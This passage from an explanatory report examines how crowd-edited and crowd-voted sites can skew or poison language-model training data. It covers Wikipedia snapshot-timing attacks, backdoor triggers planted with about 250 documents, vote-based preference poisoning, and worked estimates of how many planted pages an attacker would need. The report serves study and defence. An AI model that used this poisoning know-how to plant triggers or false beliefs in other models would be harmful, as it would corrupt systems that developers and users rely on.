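Wikimedia did not publish when each article was previously copied, but an attacker could work it out from the public edit history. The copy must have been made after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that does not. For a rarely edited article, those edits may be days apart, but each program copied articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. On average, this method gave the earlier copy time to within 27 minutes. Predictions for the next snapshot were usually within about 30 minutes of that estimate, so an attacker could expect to be wrong by no more than about an hour.

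The researchers examined edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and found that about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit they removed.

#### What the 6.5% means

An attacker has to edit a page before the snapshot is taken, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues calculated the best time to edit and estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would enter the snapshot. To be conservative, they counted only edits made before the earliest possible snapshot time, and they assumed volunteers had until the latest possible time to revert them.

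The paper describes this as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. The figure is an average success rate, not the share of articles that are open to attack. Someone who made one well-timed false edit to each of 100 articles could expect six or seven of the edits to reach the snapshot. Someone who needed to corrupt only one article could do better by choosing one with few watchers and restoring the edit after each revert. Someone who tried to change thousands of articles would do worse, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals.

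The researchers never tested the attack by editing Wikipedia because they considered that unethical. They had to identify reverts from editors' comments and assume that each revert removed the edit immediately before it. If the vandalism was older, they underestimated how long it had lasted. They also chose the best timing in hindsight, although an attacker could get close to it by studying earlier snapshots. How much a model would learn from edits that got through is a separate question.

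#### Why smaller editions were easier targets

The same calculation for 35 other languages gave success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of these editions were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers' main explanation is that the snapshots of smaller editions were more predictable. A small edition takes less time to copy, so there is less room for error. It also changes less between snapshots, so the copying speed stays steadier.

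Some of the smallest editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, looked safer than they probably were. They had few edits that could show when the copy was made, so the researchers had to use wide intervals, and their cautious method then gave very low attack success rates.

Wikipedia also makes up a larger share of the training text in these languages. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. When a small edition contains a false sentence, the training data has far less other text on the same subject to offset it than it would in English.

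#### Two ways to close the gap

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia copy articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who cannot predict when an article will be copied must keep the false text in place throughout. Editors took about 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so a random order over 24 hours would protect roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). The estimate assumes that the attacker does not use sock puppets to restore the text.

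Their more thorough proposal is for Wikimedia to copy each article, hold the copy for about a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time before releasing it. If corrections from anyone were applied, an attacker could use the delay to delete accurate text. In the researchers' data, editors had reverted about half of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Six of the ten image datasets in the same study gained protection against a related attack. The paper reports no change to Wikipedia's snapshots, however, and the acknowledgement does not show that Wikimedia later adopted either proposal. Because the edit history is public, builders could protect themselves without Wikimedia's help by waiting a week after a snapshot and removing any text that editors had since reverted.

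### What ordinary review removes

Volunteers are good at removing obvious problems, such as insults, nonsense, and unformatted articles from new accounts, but they are much less reliable at catching false articles that look genuine. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. The participants chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust the better-formatted article.

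The same habit can count against honest newcomers. In Kumar's data, editors wrongly flagged 960 genuine articles as hoaxes before clearing them. These articles had even less formatting than the successful hoaxes, and their authors were often new to the site. Editors may also have deleted some true articles by mistake, and the study would have counted those as hoaxes.

A false claim with a footnote can survive because reviewers commonly check that a source is present and that the text is not plagiarised, but few will track down a Russian history book to see whether it supports a sentence in Chinese. The usual checks also fail when nobody reviewing an edition speaks its language well, or when the administrators want the false version to stay. Delaying each snapshot would not help in any of these cases, since a delay removes only what editors revert. The Kashin silver mine entry would have survived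 a delay of even a year.

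## Whose language and interests are over-represented?

Even when users follow the rules, a crowd-voted site can give a language model a lopsided picture of how people write and what interests them, because the site shows what its own users chose, and they differ from the general public. Their habits can reach a model through its vocabulary, the style its builders filter for, and the meanings it learns for slang.

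### Who writes and who votes

The sites publish little about who votes, so the best figures come from surveys of users. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of American men and 17% of American women said they used Reddit, as did 44% of adults under 30 but only 3% of those 65 or over. The Wikimedia Foundation's surveys have put women at roughly 10% to 15% of Wikipedia editors. About 92% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 developer survey were men, although many of them may never post or vote on the site. The evidence is weakest for Urban Dictionary, which VICE described about nine years ago as having a mostly male audience aged 15 to 24. That description covers readers, who may differ from the people who write definitions.

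Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found that during Wikipedia's first ten years, 1% of its editors wrote about 77% of its content.

Even a moderate imbalance among voters can decide which answer a model learns to prefer. If the United States has equal numbers of men and women, Pew's figures imply that about 61% of American Reddit users are men. If 80% of men preferred one of two answers and 80% of women preferred the other, 1,000 voters split evenly between men and women would give each answer 500 votes. If 61% of the voters were men, the men's favourite would win by 566 to 434.

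A builder who turns this result into a preference pair labels the men's favourite as better and discards the margin. If the same split occurs in thousands of threads, the men's favourite wins every one of those comparisons in the reward model's training data, although 43% of voters disagreed.

### When a username becomes a word

Contributors can also affect a model without receiving any votes. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. OpenAI used a method called byte-pair encoding to make the list for GPT-2, and reused the list for GPT-3. The method starts with 256 single-byte tokens, bytes being the units in which computers store text. A program then repeatedly finds the pair of tokens that most often appears side by side in a large sample of text and joins it into a new token. After 50,000 joins and the addition of one special token, the list had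 50,257 tokens. Common words get their own token, while rarer words are made up of several.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that some of these tokens made OpenAI's models behave erratically. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model answered similar requests with evasions, insults or strings of unrelated letters.

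They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token on the list and gave ChatGPT the few thousand it failed to repeat. This left 374 problem tokens, of which 241 were mostly harmless fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed as "physics". The other 133 or so caused stranger behaviour.

Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the names to r/counting, a subreddit whose members count upwards one post at a time. Six of its most active members had usernames that became tokens, in whole or in part. One was probably davidjl123, who had posted there 163,477 times, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*.

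The program counts how often a string appears, not how many people use it. It numbers tokens in the order it creates them, starting with the most frequent pairs. The token "davidjl" is number 23,282, so about 27,000 tokens came from pairs that were no more common in the sample. Some tokens are only leftovers from building longer ones. "TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and "TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090, which suggests that the shorter one was mainly a step towards the longer one. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* examines such leftovers.

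#### Why the names caused errors

A model represents each token's meaning with a list of numbers. These start out random, and training adjusts them as the token appears in different contexts. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that OpenAI built its vocabulary from rawer text than it later used for training. If the vocabulary sample included r/counting but the training text did not, the model would have had a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and almost no examples to learn its meaning from.

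OpenAI has not released either body of text, so this explanation is an inference. *Glitch Token Catalog* supports it by counting how often GPT-2's tokens appear in OpenWebText, a public recreation of the model's training data. The rarest tokens largely matched those already known to cause trouble.

OpenAI appeared to have fixed ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but that June GPT-4 still misread "davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The practical harm was small because few people ask a chatbot about champion counters. The case matters more as a warning about filtering, because removing the counting threads from the training text, though probably sensible, left the counters' names in the vocabulary.

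#### Spam in Chinese vocabularies

OpenAI's later vocabulary for GPT-4o had a similar problem in Chinese, with a different cause. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, examined the vocabulary's 100 longest Chinese tokens and found only three common enough for everyday conversation, MIT Technology Review reported in May 2024. Most of the others were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Qingjie Zhang and colleagues estimated that more than 23% of the vocabulary's Chinese tokens longer than two characters concerned pornography or online gambling.

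The members of r/counting were pursuing a hobby, while spammers repeat phrases to attract visitors, but the program that builds a vocabulary treats both kinds of writing as frequent text. A token shows only that a phrase was common in the sample used to build the vocabulary. The phrase may have appeared often, rarely or never in the model's training data.

### What a classifier learns from one subreddit

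Reddit's habits have a wider effect through the DataComp-LM quality classifier, which learned what good text looks like partly from top-scoring answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, calculated how strongly each word pushed the classifier towards "good" or "bad". Some of the strongest were:

| Raises a page's score | Weight | Lowers a page's score | Weight |
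|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 672 | Comment | −466 |
| Answer: | 620 | Posted | −450 |
| Edit: | 566 | Post | −443 |
| ELI5 | 419 | Comments | −377 |
| AI | 403 | 2012 | −279 |

Reddit users write "Edit:" when they add to a post after publishing it, and put "ELI5" in front of questions on r/ExplainLikeImFive. Neither term makes an explanation clearer or more accurate. "Answer:" may come from the synthetic instructions that made up the other half of the good examples.

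A single "ELI5" will not get a long page selected, because the classifier averages over all the words on the page. The classifier also uses pairs of words, which the table leaves out, but Shum and colleagues found that ignoring pairs changed a page's score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Together, these preferences changed which sites the classifier selected. Reddit supplied 0.53% of the selected text. In a random sample of the same pool, it was not among the top 15 sites, so its share was at most about 0.06%. The classifier therefore increased Reddit's share at least eightfold. Stack Overflow's share rose to 0.46% from a similarly low level, while Wikipedia's rose only from 0.36% to 0.44%.

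#### Good pages with a score of zero

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, trained their own classifier on the same kinds of examples and looked at its most extreme scores. It gave some meaningless strings of symbols a 100% estimated probability of being good, and gave 0% to many well-written pages, especially ones that resembled news articles. One of those pages listed donations made during the Covid-19 pandemic by companies including a fashion label that was making mask covers for medical workers.

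Seo and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to recognise the format of its examples. News articles were common among the ordinary web pages labelled "bad" but almost absent from the questions and answers labelled "good". The synthetic instructions contained a lot of code and mathematics, so noise full of symbols may have resembled them. The researchers were promoting a rival filter and do not report what share of pages had such scores. Their examples show that the recipe can produce serious errors, but not how often the released classifier makes them.

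A people's history group that publishes its interviews as news reports could therefore be less represented than a forum that discusses the same events as questions and answers, even if nobody on the forum did anything to cause it.

#### Other filters favour other communities

Dropping Reddit from the examples does not make a filter neutral. Shum and colleagues built a filter that uses no votes. They measured how well six existing models predicted each page in a sample, favored the pages that the stronger models predicted better, and trained a classifier to find similar ones. Models trained on the pages it selected outperformed those trained on the DataComp-LM classifier's selections.

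The new filter increased Wikipedia's share to 3.12%. It also increased the shares of two archives of amateur erotic stories, Nifty from 0.11% to 0.69% and Literotica from 0.06% to 0.45%. The word "tho", an informal spelling of "though", was among the filter's strongest signs of a bad page. Changing the filter reduced Reddit's advantage but gave new advantages to other groups of writers and penalised a common way of writing online.

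### What a model learns about slang

IBM met this problem early with Watson, the question-answering system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Eric Brown, the researcher in charge of Watson, told Fortune in January 2013 that his team had tried to teach it informal language by giving it Urban Dictionary. Watson could not distinguish polite language from profanity, and it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. The team removed the dictionary and built a filter to stop the swearing. Brown said Watson had also picked up bad habits from Wikipedia.

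That is a single anecdote about a system very different from today's chatbots, and swearing is easier to notice than a wrong or hostile definition. VICE found an Urban Dictionary entry that defined "woman" as "a manipulative human". Training data also contains that word in millions of other sentences, so one entry should have little effect on what a model learns. But a new slang term may appear in very few other places. If its top definition is a subculture's private joke or a slur, that definition could supply much of what a model learns about the term.

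Professional editors do not completely solve this problem. VICE notes that in 2016 an anthropologist criticised the *Oxford Dictionary of English* for sexist example sentences, including one about a "rabid feminist". Older dictionaries also left out many sexual terms or defined them so coyly that readers learned nothing, while Urban Dictionary explains words that other reference works avoided.

#### Training on Urban Dictionary alone

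In *Urban Dictionary Embeddings for Slang NLP Applications*, Wilson, Magdy and colleagues (2020) tested what a program could learn from Urban Dictionary. They copied the site in October 2019, when it covered about 2 million terms, and used the text to make word embeddings. These represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The researchers ignored the votes, so an unpopular entry counted as much as a popular one.

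The researchers compared the Urban Dictionary embeddings with others made from far more text. Urban Dictionary supplied about 200 million tokens, while the others came from 27 billion to 600 billion tokens of tweets, web pages or news. The researchers used each set to classify tweets by sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and to detect sarcasm. The table shows the percentage classified correctly, with and without phrases of up to five words as additional clues.

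| Task | Best Urban Dictionary set | Best other set |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, single words | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Sentiment, with phrases | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Sarcasm, single words | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| Sarcasm, with phrases | 81.2 | 81.0 |

The gains are small, and the embeddings made from tweets did best once the sentiment classifier could use phrases. Still, the Urban Dictionary embeddings did impressively well with less than a hundredth of the text. They were also the only ones that placed "nmhbu" ("not much, how 'bout you?") near other greetings. Three of the other four sets did not contain it, and the fourth put it near street names.

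The Urban Dictionary sets were weaker on ordinary words. In the other sets, the closest words to "giraffe" included "elephant" and "zebra". In the Urban Dictionary sets, they included "girrhino" and "ostraffe", invented names for crosses between a giraffe and a rhino or an ostrich. Wilson and colleagues note that some of these joke words had very few votes and suggest that filtering by votes might remove them, but such a filter would not remove a joke that many voters enjoyed.

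#### Definitions are a poor substitute for conversation

Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Slang Representation Methods*, tested slang dictionaries with newer models on identifying sentiment, hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They compared BERT, trained mostly on books and Wikipedia, with BERTweet, a version trained on about 873 million tweets.

In tests by Kolla and colleagues, BERTweet outperformed BERT on hate speech, offensive language and sentiment. Further training on two slang dictionaries raised BERTweet's accuracy on hate speech from 82.4% to 85.6%, made no difference on offensive language, and slightly lowered accuracy on sentiment. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that dictionaries helped only the simpler word embeddings.

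The benefit was limited partly because each slang word appeared only three or four times in the dictionaries' usage examples. To illustrate the problem, the researchers asked models to fill the blank in "This place is amazing. It is ___". BERTweet supplied "awesome", while a BERT model trained from scratch on slang dictionaries supplied a full stop.

BERT's vocabulary also split "lol" into "lo" and "l". When Kolla and colleagues added slang words to BERTweet's vocabulary as whole tokens, accuracy fell on all three tasks. As with the names from r/counting, giving a word its own token helps little if the model is trained on too few examples of people using it.

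Newer models know more slang but still have gaps. In *Toward Informal Language Processing* (2024), Zhewei Sun and colleagues built a test from film subtitles, with tasks such as spotting slang and identifying which country or period it came from. GPT-4 did well without special training, but much smaller models did about as well after training on the subtitle data, which also substantially improved GPT-3.5. These results support training models on a wide range of informal text, of which Urban Dictionary is only one source.

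### Who disappears when a builder removes text

Dataset builders often try to remove abuse by discarding every page that contains a blocklisted word, but people do not all use those words in the same way. Kolla and colleagues point out that "bitch" can be an insult or part of a happy greeting between friends, and a blocklist removes both.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues measured the effect in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White American English. Although it was meant to remove abuse, it also removed a disproportionate number of pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people, who are often targets of that abuse. Many of these pages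 were not offensive.

The same can happen to an entire subject or language when a filter discards whatever looks unusual. Seo and colleagues tested a common filter that removes pages that a small model predicts unusually well or poorly. The filter raised a larger model's average score across 20 tests from 5.8 to 8.2, which hid a drop from 13.2 to 7.9 on symbolic problems, such as code and mathematics.

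One filter compares how common a page's tokens are with what is typical for the whole collection. When its developers added Chinese text equal to 1% of the English text, the filter marked nearly all of the Chinese as noise. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20% of the English, the filter marked only about 10% of it, the share expected by chance. The filter treated the Chinese text as normal because there was more of it, not because the writing had improved.

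Stack Exchange can cancel a voting ring's votes without affecting anyone else's. Over-representation involves no false votes to cancel, so a dataset builder has to reduce one community's share or find more text from the others. Seo's Chinese experiment suggests that finding more text can also protect text that a filter would otherwise discard.

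## How much planted text does it take to change a trained model?

A false entry can reach a training set without changing the model's answers. Whether it changes them depends on how many texts repeat the claim and how many accurate texts contradict it. Researchers have used 250 documents to change a model's response to a phrase that appeared nowhere else in its training data. Changing its answer about a fact that thousands of pages state correctly takes far more documents.

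### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Researchers used to measure this kind of attack as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needs to plant 0.1% of the data, large models are safer, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most people could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

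Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each model's text. A rise of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

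The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The extra clean text in the largest model's training data gave it no protection, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, or about one in 620,000, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model.

Two more tests gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a chatbot (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

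Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a model into a commercial chatbot, and they say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

### Why a fact is harder to change than a trigger

The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so the rest of the corpus had no examples of what should normally follow it. Similarly, an invented word on Urban Dictionary has few or no uses elsewhere. But someone who wants a model to name the wrong capital of France has to compete with every page that says the capital is Paris.

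A simple formula shows the difference. If a model only copied the frequencies in its training data, its chance of giving the false answer would be

false texts ÷ (false texts + true texts).

If a corpus contains 250 false texts on a subject and no true ones, the false texts make up 100% of the texts on that subject, however much unrelated text the corpus contains. Adding 10,000 true texts lowers that share to 2.4%.

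#### Errors that agree with one another

Real models do not follow the formula exactly, partly because false texts may contradict each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained unrelated errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct version 59% of the probability. When they all followed the same false rule, the correct version got 48.8%, close to the 50% expected from frequency alone.

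When the errors were consistent, their frequency strongly affected which version the model preferred. It preferred the false version in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong. The models also failed to favour the truth in Wikipedia paragraphs where Krestnikov had consistently replaced one name with another, such as every "France" with "Japan".

Ordinary vandals rarely coordinate their inventions, which gives the true version an advantage. Zhemao's 206 articles of invented Russian history supported one another, so a model would have been more likely to learn their claims than uncoordinated falsehoods. But Krestnikov's models had at most about 3 billion parameters and learned mostly from artificial problems. The truth also gained an advantage over one consistent error, for reasons that remain unclear.

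#### Overwriting what a model already knows

Developers often update an existing model instead of training one from scratch, so false statements in the new text can contradict facts the model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four models on text about a small set of well-known facts and varied how much of that text was false.

| False share of the new text | Answers that gave the false version |
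|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

The model's existing knowledge seems to have given it some protection, since text that was half false changed only about a third of the answers. Surprisingly, familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. But the experiment treated every fact the same way, whereas on the web far more pages correctly state a famous fact than a specialised one. The new text also consisted only of statements about these facts, which would make up a much smaller share of any normal update.

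#### Counting documents

*Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on AI-written documents that presented a false claim as true. The models typically began to accept the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used fewer documents on a model with 8 billion parameters. The rate of belief was 8% with one document per false fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Some of the 8% may be errors the model would have made anyway. The two experiments used different claims and tests of belief, so neither gives a threshold that applies to every model.

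A 2025 study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* appears to show that much less is enough. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful responses increased by 4.8% when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training set, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The study used no trigger phrase.

That percentage is a share of the whole training set, not of the text on the affected subjects. In a set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 2,000 pages of 500 tokens each. If the set also contained 2,000 accurate pages on the same narrow subject, half of its text on that subject would be false.

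#### A wrong answer and a wrong decision

Even a model that repeats a falsehood may not use it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then asked each model true-or-false questions about groups of cities and applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick one of eight cities. This picked the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time.

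Asking a model a direct question can also fail to reveal damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained another model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that falsely said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. After training on 100 misleading passages, which made up 1.76% of the new text, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for a model trained on corrected versions of the posts.

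Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed the other 8. Tian and Rizoiu do not suggest that any deployed model learned from these posts.

### Does the effect survive later training?

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether this further training removes the effects of planted text. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Some of the planted text favoured one brand of printer over another, and some contained false comparisons, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

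The models still favoured the planted answers after both stages of later training. But 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens is 100 million tokens, far more than a prankster could write by hand. A trigger that made models produce gibberish survived later training when planted text was only 0.001% of the data, while one meant to make them comply with harmful requests did not reliably survive even at 0.1%.

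Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that later training removed much more. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how much more often the model preferred that company. The table shows the change in percentage points for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

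| Planted share of training tokens | After pretraining | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The lowest share of planted text came to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments. At the highest share, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, planted opinions would fade even more in today's much larger models, but Zhang's results with larger models give reason to doubt this. The two teams used different instruction data, and both used far less of it than a commercial developer would.

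Adding clean data does not always reduce the effect of planted text. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training that left out the affected countries did not remove the false capitals, and in one test the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning used a fixed 600 poisoned examples, adding clean examples of the same kind could make the model adopt a planted persona more often. When the clean examples were general instructions instead, the model almost never adopted it.

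Training on the correct facts worked better, though not always completely. Tian and Rizoiu found that it restored the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But one set of models, trained on false statements in place of true ones, scored only 10.8% in the guessing game, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web, the corrected models scored 82.7%.

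### Copies, paraphrases and deduplication

One false entry can become many texts. Mirror sites republish whole pages, scrapers copy passages to fill sites that carry advertising, and people or AI systems restate the claim in their own words. Builders remove repeated text by deduplication. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each page and discards pages with matching fingerprints, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint.

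To catch near-copies, many builders break each page into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and compare the sets:

similarity = sequences found on both pages ÷ sequences found on either page.

A program might discard one of two pages if their similarity exceeds 80%. Suppose two unrelated pages of about 1,000 words quote the same 40-word definition. Of the roughly 1,960 different five-word sequences in the two pages, they share 36, a similarity of less than 2%, so the program would keep both.

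Paraphrases are even harder to catch by matching wording. "The Kashin mine employed 30,000 slaves" and "Some 30,000 enslaved workers dug silver at Kashin" make nearly the same claim but share no two consecutive words. A dataset builder could compare meanings instead, but might then delete legitimate pages that independently report the same fact.

Graf and colleagues tested how much planted text would get through a real processing pipeline by inserting comments into saved copies of web pages and applying the filters used for Olmo 3. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of success, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Whole-page deduplication made no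 difference.

Some builders also have a language model rewrite the web pages in their training data. In Graf's tests, this removed the more artificial kinds of poison, such as gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. Rewriting can therefore turn one false page into several differently worded texts that deduplication will not match.

Varied wording matters most when the planted claim is implausible. *Believe It or Not* found that repeating a small set of documents worked well for plausible falsehoods. But for one implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 and kept the amount of training the same. An absurd definition therefore needs many paraphrases, though a mirror site that repeats the same text may be enough to spread a believable one.

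### An estimate for two false entries

Suppose someone posts two false entries. One defines an obscure term that no other source explains, and the other gets a fact wrong about a well-covered subject. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow:

- For each entry, 20 sites copy the text word for word and another 20 paraphrase it.
- Deduplication removes all the word-for-word copies, which is generous to the builder.
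- A quality filter keeps one page in ten.
- A model rewrites each remaining page ten times. Two thirds of the rewrites of false pages keep the false claim, while rewrites of honest pages are all accurate.
- The obscure term has no honest pages, and the well-covered fact has 100,000.

| | Obscure term | Well-covered fact |
|---|---|---|
| False pages on the web | 41 | 41 |
| After deduplication | 21 | 21 |
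| After the quality filter | About 2 | About 2 |
| False texts after rewriting | About 15 | About 15 |
| Honest texts after the same steps | 0 | 110,000 |
| False share of texts on the subject | 100% | 0.014% |

For the obscure term, 15 texts falls between the one document that gave a belief rate of 8% and the 100 that gave 28%, so a model might repeat the false definition sometimes but not reliably. It might learn an invented word more easily than those figures suggest, because it has no earlier knowledge to overcome. For the well-covered fact, 15 false texts among 110,000 genuine ones should make almost no difference.

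Under the same assumptions, each page that passes the filter produces about 7.7 false texts, and an attacker would have to add about 130 differently worded pages to reach 100 texts on the obscure term. Krestnikov's model usually preferred the consistent error when 60% of the texts were false. Reaching that share on the well-covered fact would take 165,000 false texts, which would require about 215,000 pages.

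Different assumptions could change these totals, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but the gap between the two entries would remain large. Many builders add a snapshot of Wikipedia directly, so an entry there could skip the quality filter, and some builders repeat the snapshot during training. This would noticeably increase the number of texts on the obscure term but barely change the false share for the well-covered fact.

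### When the poison is a vote

A manipulated vote adds no text, but it can reverse the label in a preference pair.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned Stanford Human Preferences, the dataset built from Reddit votes. They added 3,500 pairs to about 349,000 (1%) to promote favourable or hostile mentions of a target such as Coca-Cola or refugees. The resulting reward model preferred the planted replies to the ones Reddit users had chosen in 89.8% of comparisons, up from 64.7% without poisoning. In most experiments, one round of training with this reward model was enough to double how often a language model produced the intended mentions.

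The researchers wrote and labelled new replies, and also used 2,000 of them as examples for the language model to imitate. A Reddit user could do something similar by posting comments and voting for them with sock puppets. A group that only votes has less control over what the model learns, because it can only choose between existing answers.

Preference labels can teach facts as well as style. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. In the attack it describes, a user asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. To measure how much such labels could teach, the researchers first added poisoned examples directly to the training data. When 10% of 2,000 examples promoted false claims, such as the existence of an animal called a "wag", the model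 chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. The wag resembles the obscure term in the estimate because no honest text denies that it exists.

Souly found that the number of planted texts needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but theory suggests that this does not always hold for preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset. This is plausible because, without a rare trigger, planted preferences have to outweigh honest ones across the whole dataset. An attacker who can choose which labels to reverse needs fewer pairs, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for reducing the number further. But a voting ring rarely knows which pairs a model builder will use.

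If an attacker needed to corrupt 1% of Alibaba's 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, they would have to reverse 150,000 labels. When two answers are one vote apart, reversing the label takes two votes, one on each answer, so the campaign would need about 300,000 votes. The total could be lower, because moving one answer can reverse its label against several others. The reversed pairs would also need something in common, such as praise for one product. A ring that votes for its members' answers on unrelated questions adds errors to the data but gives the model no consistent pattern to learn.

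### Four links from a manipulated page to a model's answer

To show that manipulation of a crowd-voted site changed a particular model, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. Someone manipulated the site.
2. The manipulated text or votes were in the model's training data.
3. Data of that kind and amount can change a model.
4. The model's output came from that manipulation and not from another source.

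The laboratory experiments support the third link, with the limits already described. The table shows how well several real cases support the other three. The second link requires more than evidence that a builder used Stack Exchange, because moderators may have cancelled the false votes before the builder copied the site.

| Case | Manipulation | In the training data | Output traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
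| Voting ring that Brad Larson removed from Stack Overflow | Yes | Builders used the site's votes, but perhaps not this ring's | Not shown |
| Zhemao's invented Russian history | Yes | Probably, in Google's multilingual BERT | Not shown |
| Reddit votes bought by Hack PR | Yes, by the firm's own account | Possible but unconfirmed | Not shown |
| Usernames from r/counting | No, the members were pursuing a hobby | Inferred from OpenAI's token list | Yes, the names caused errors |
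| Watson and Urban Dictionary | None reported | Yes | Yes, according to IBM |
| Misleading bushfire posts | The posts were misleading, but this was not a test of votes or edits | Only in models that Tian and Rizoiu trained | Yes, in the laboratory |

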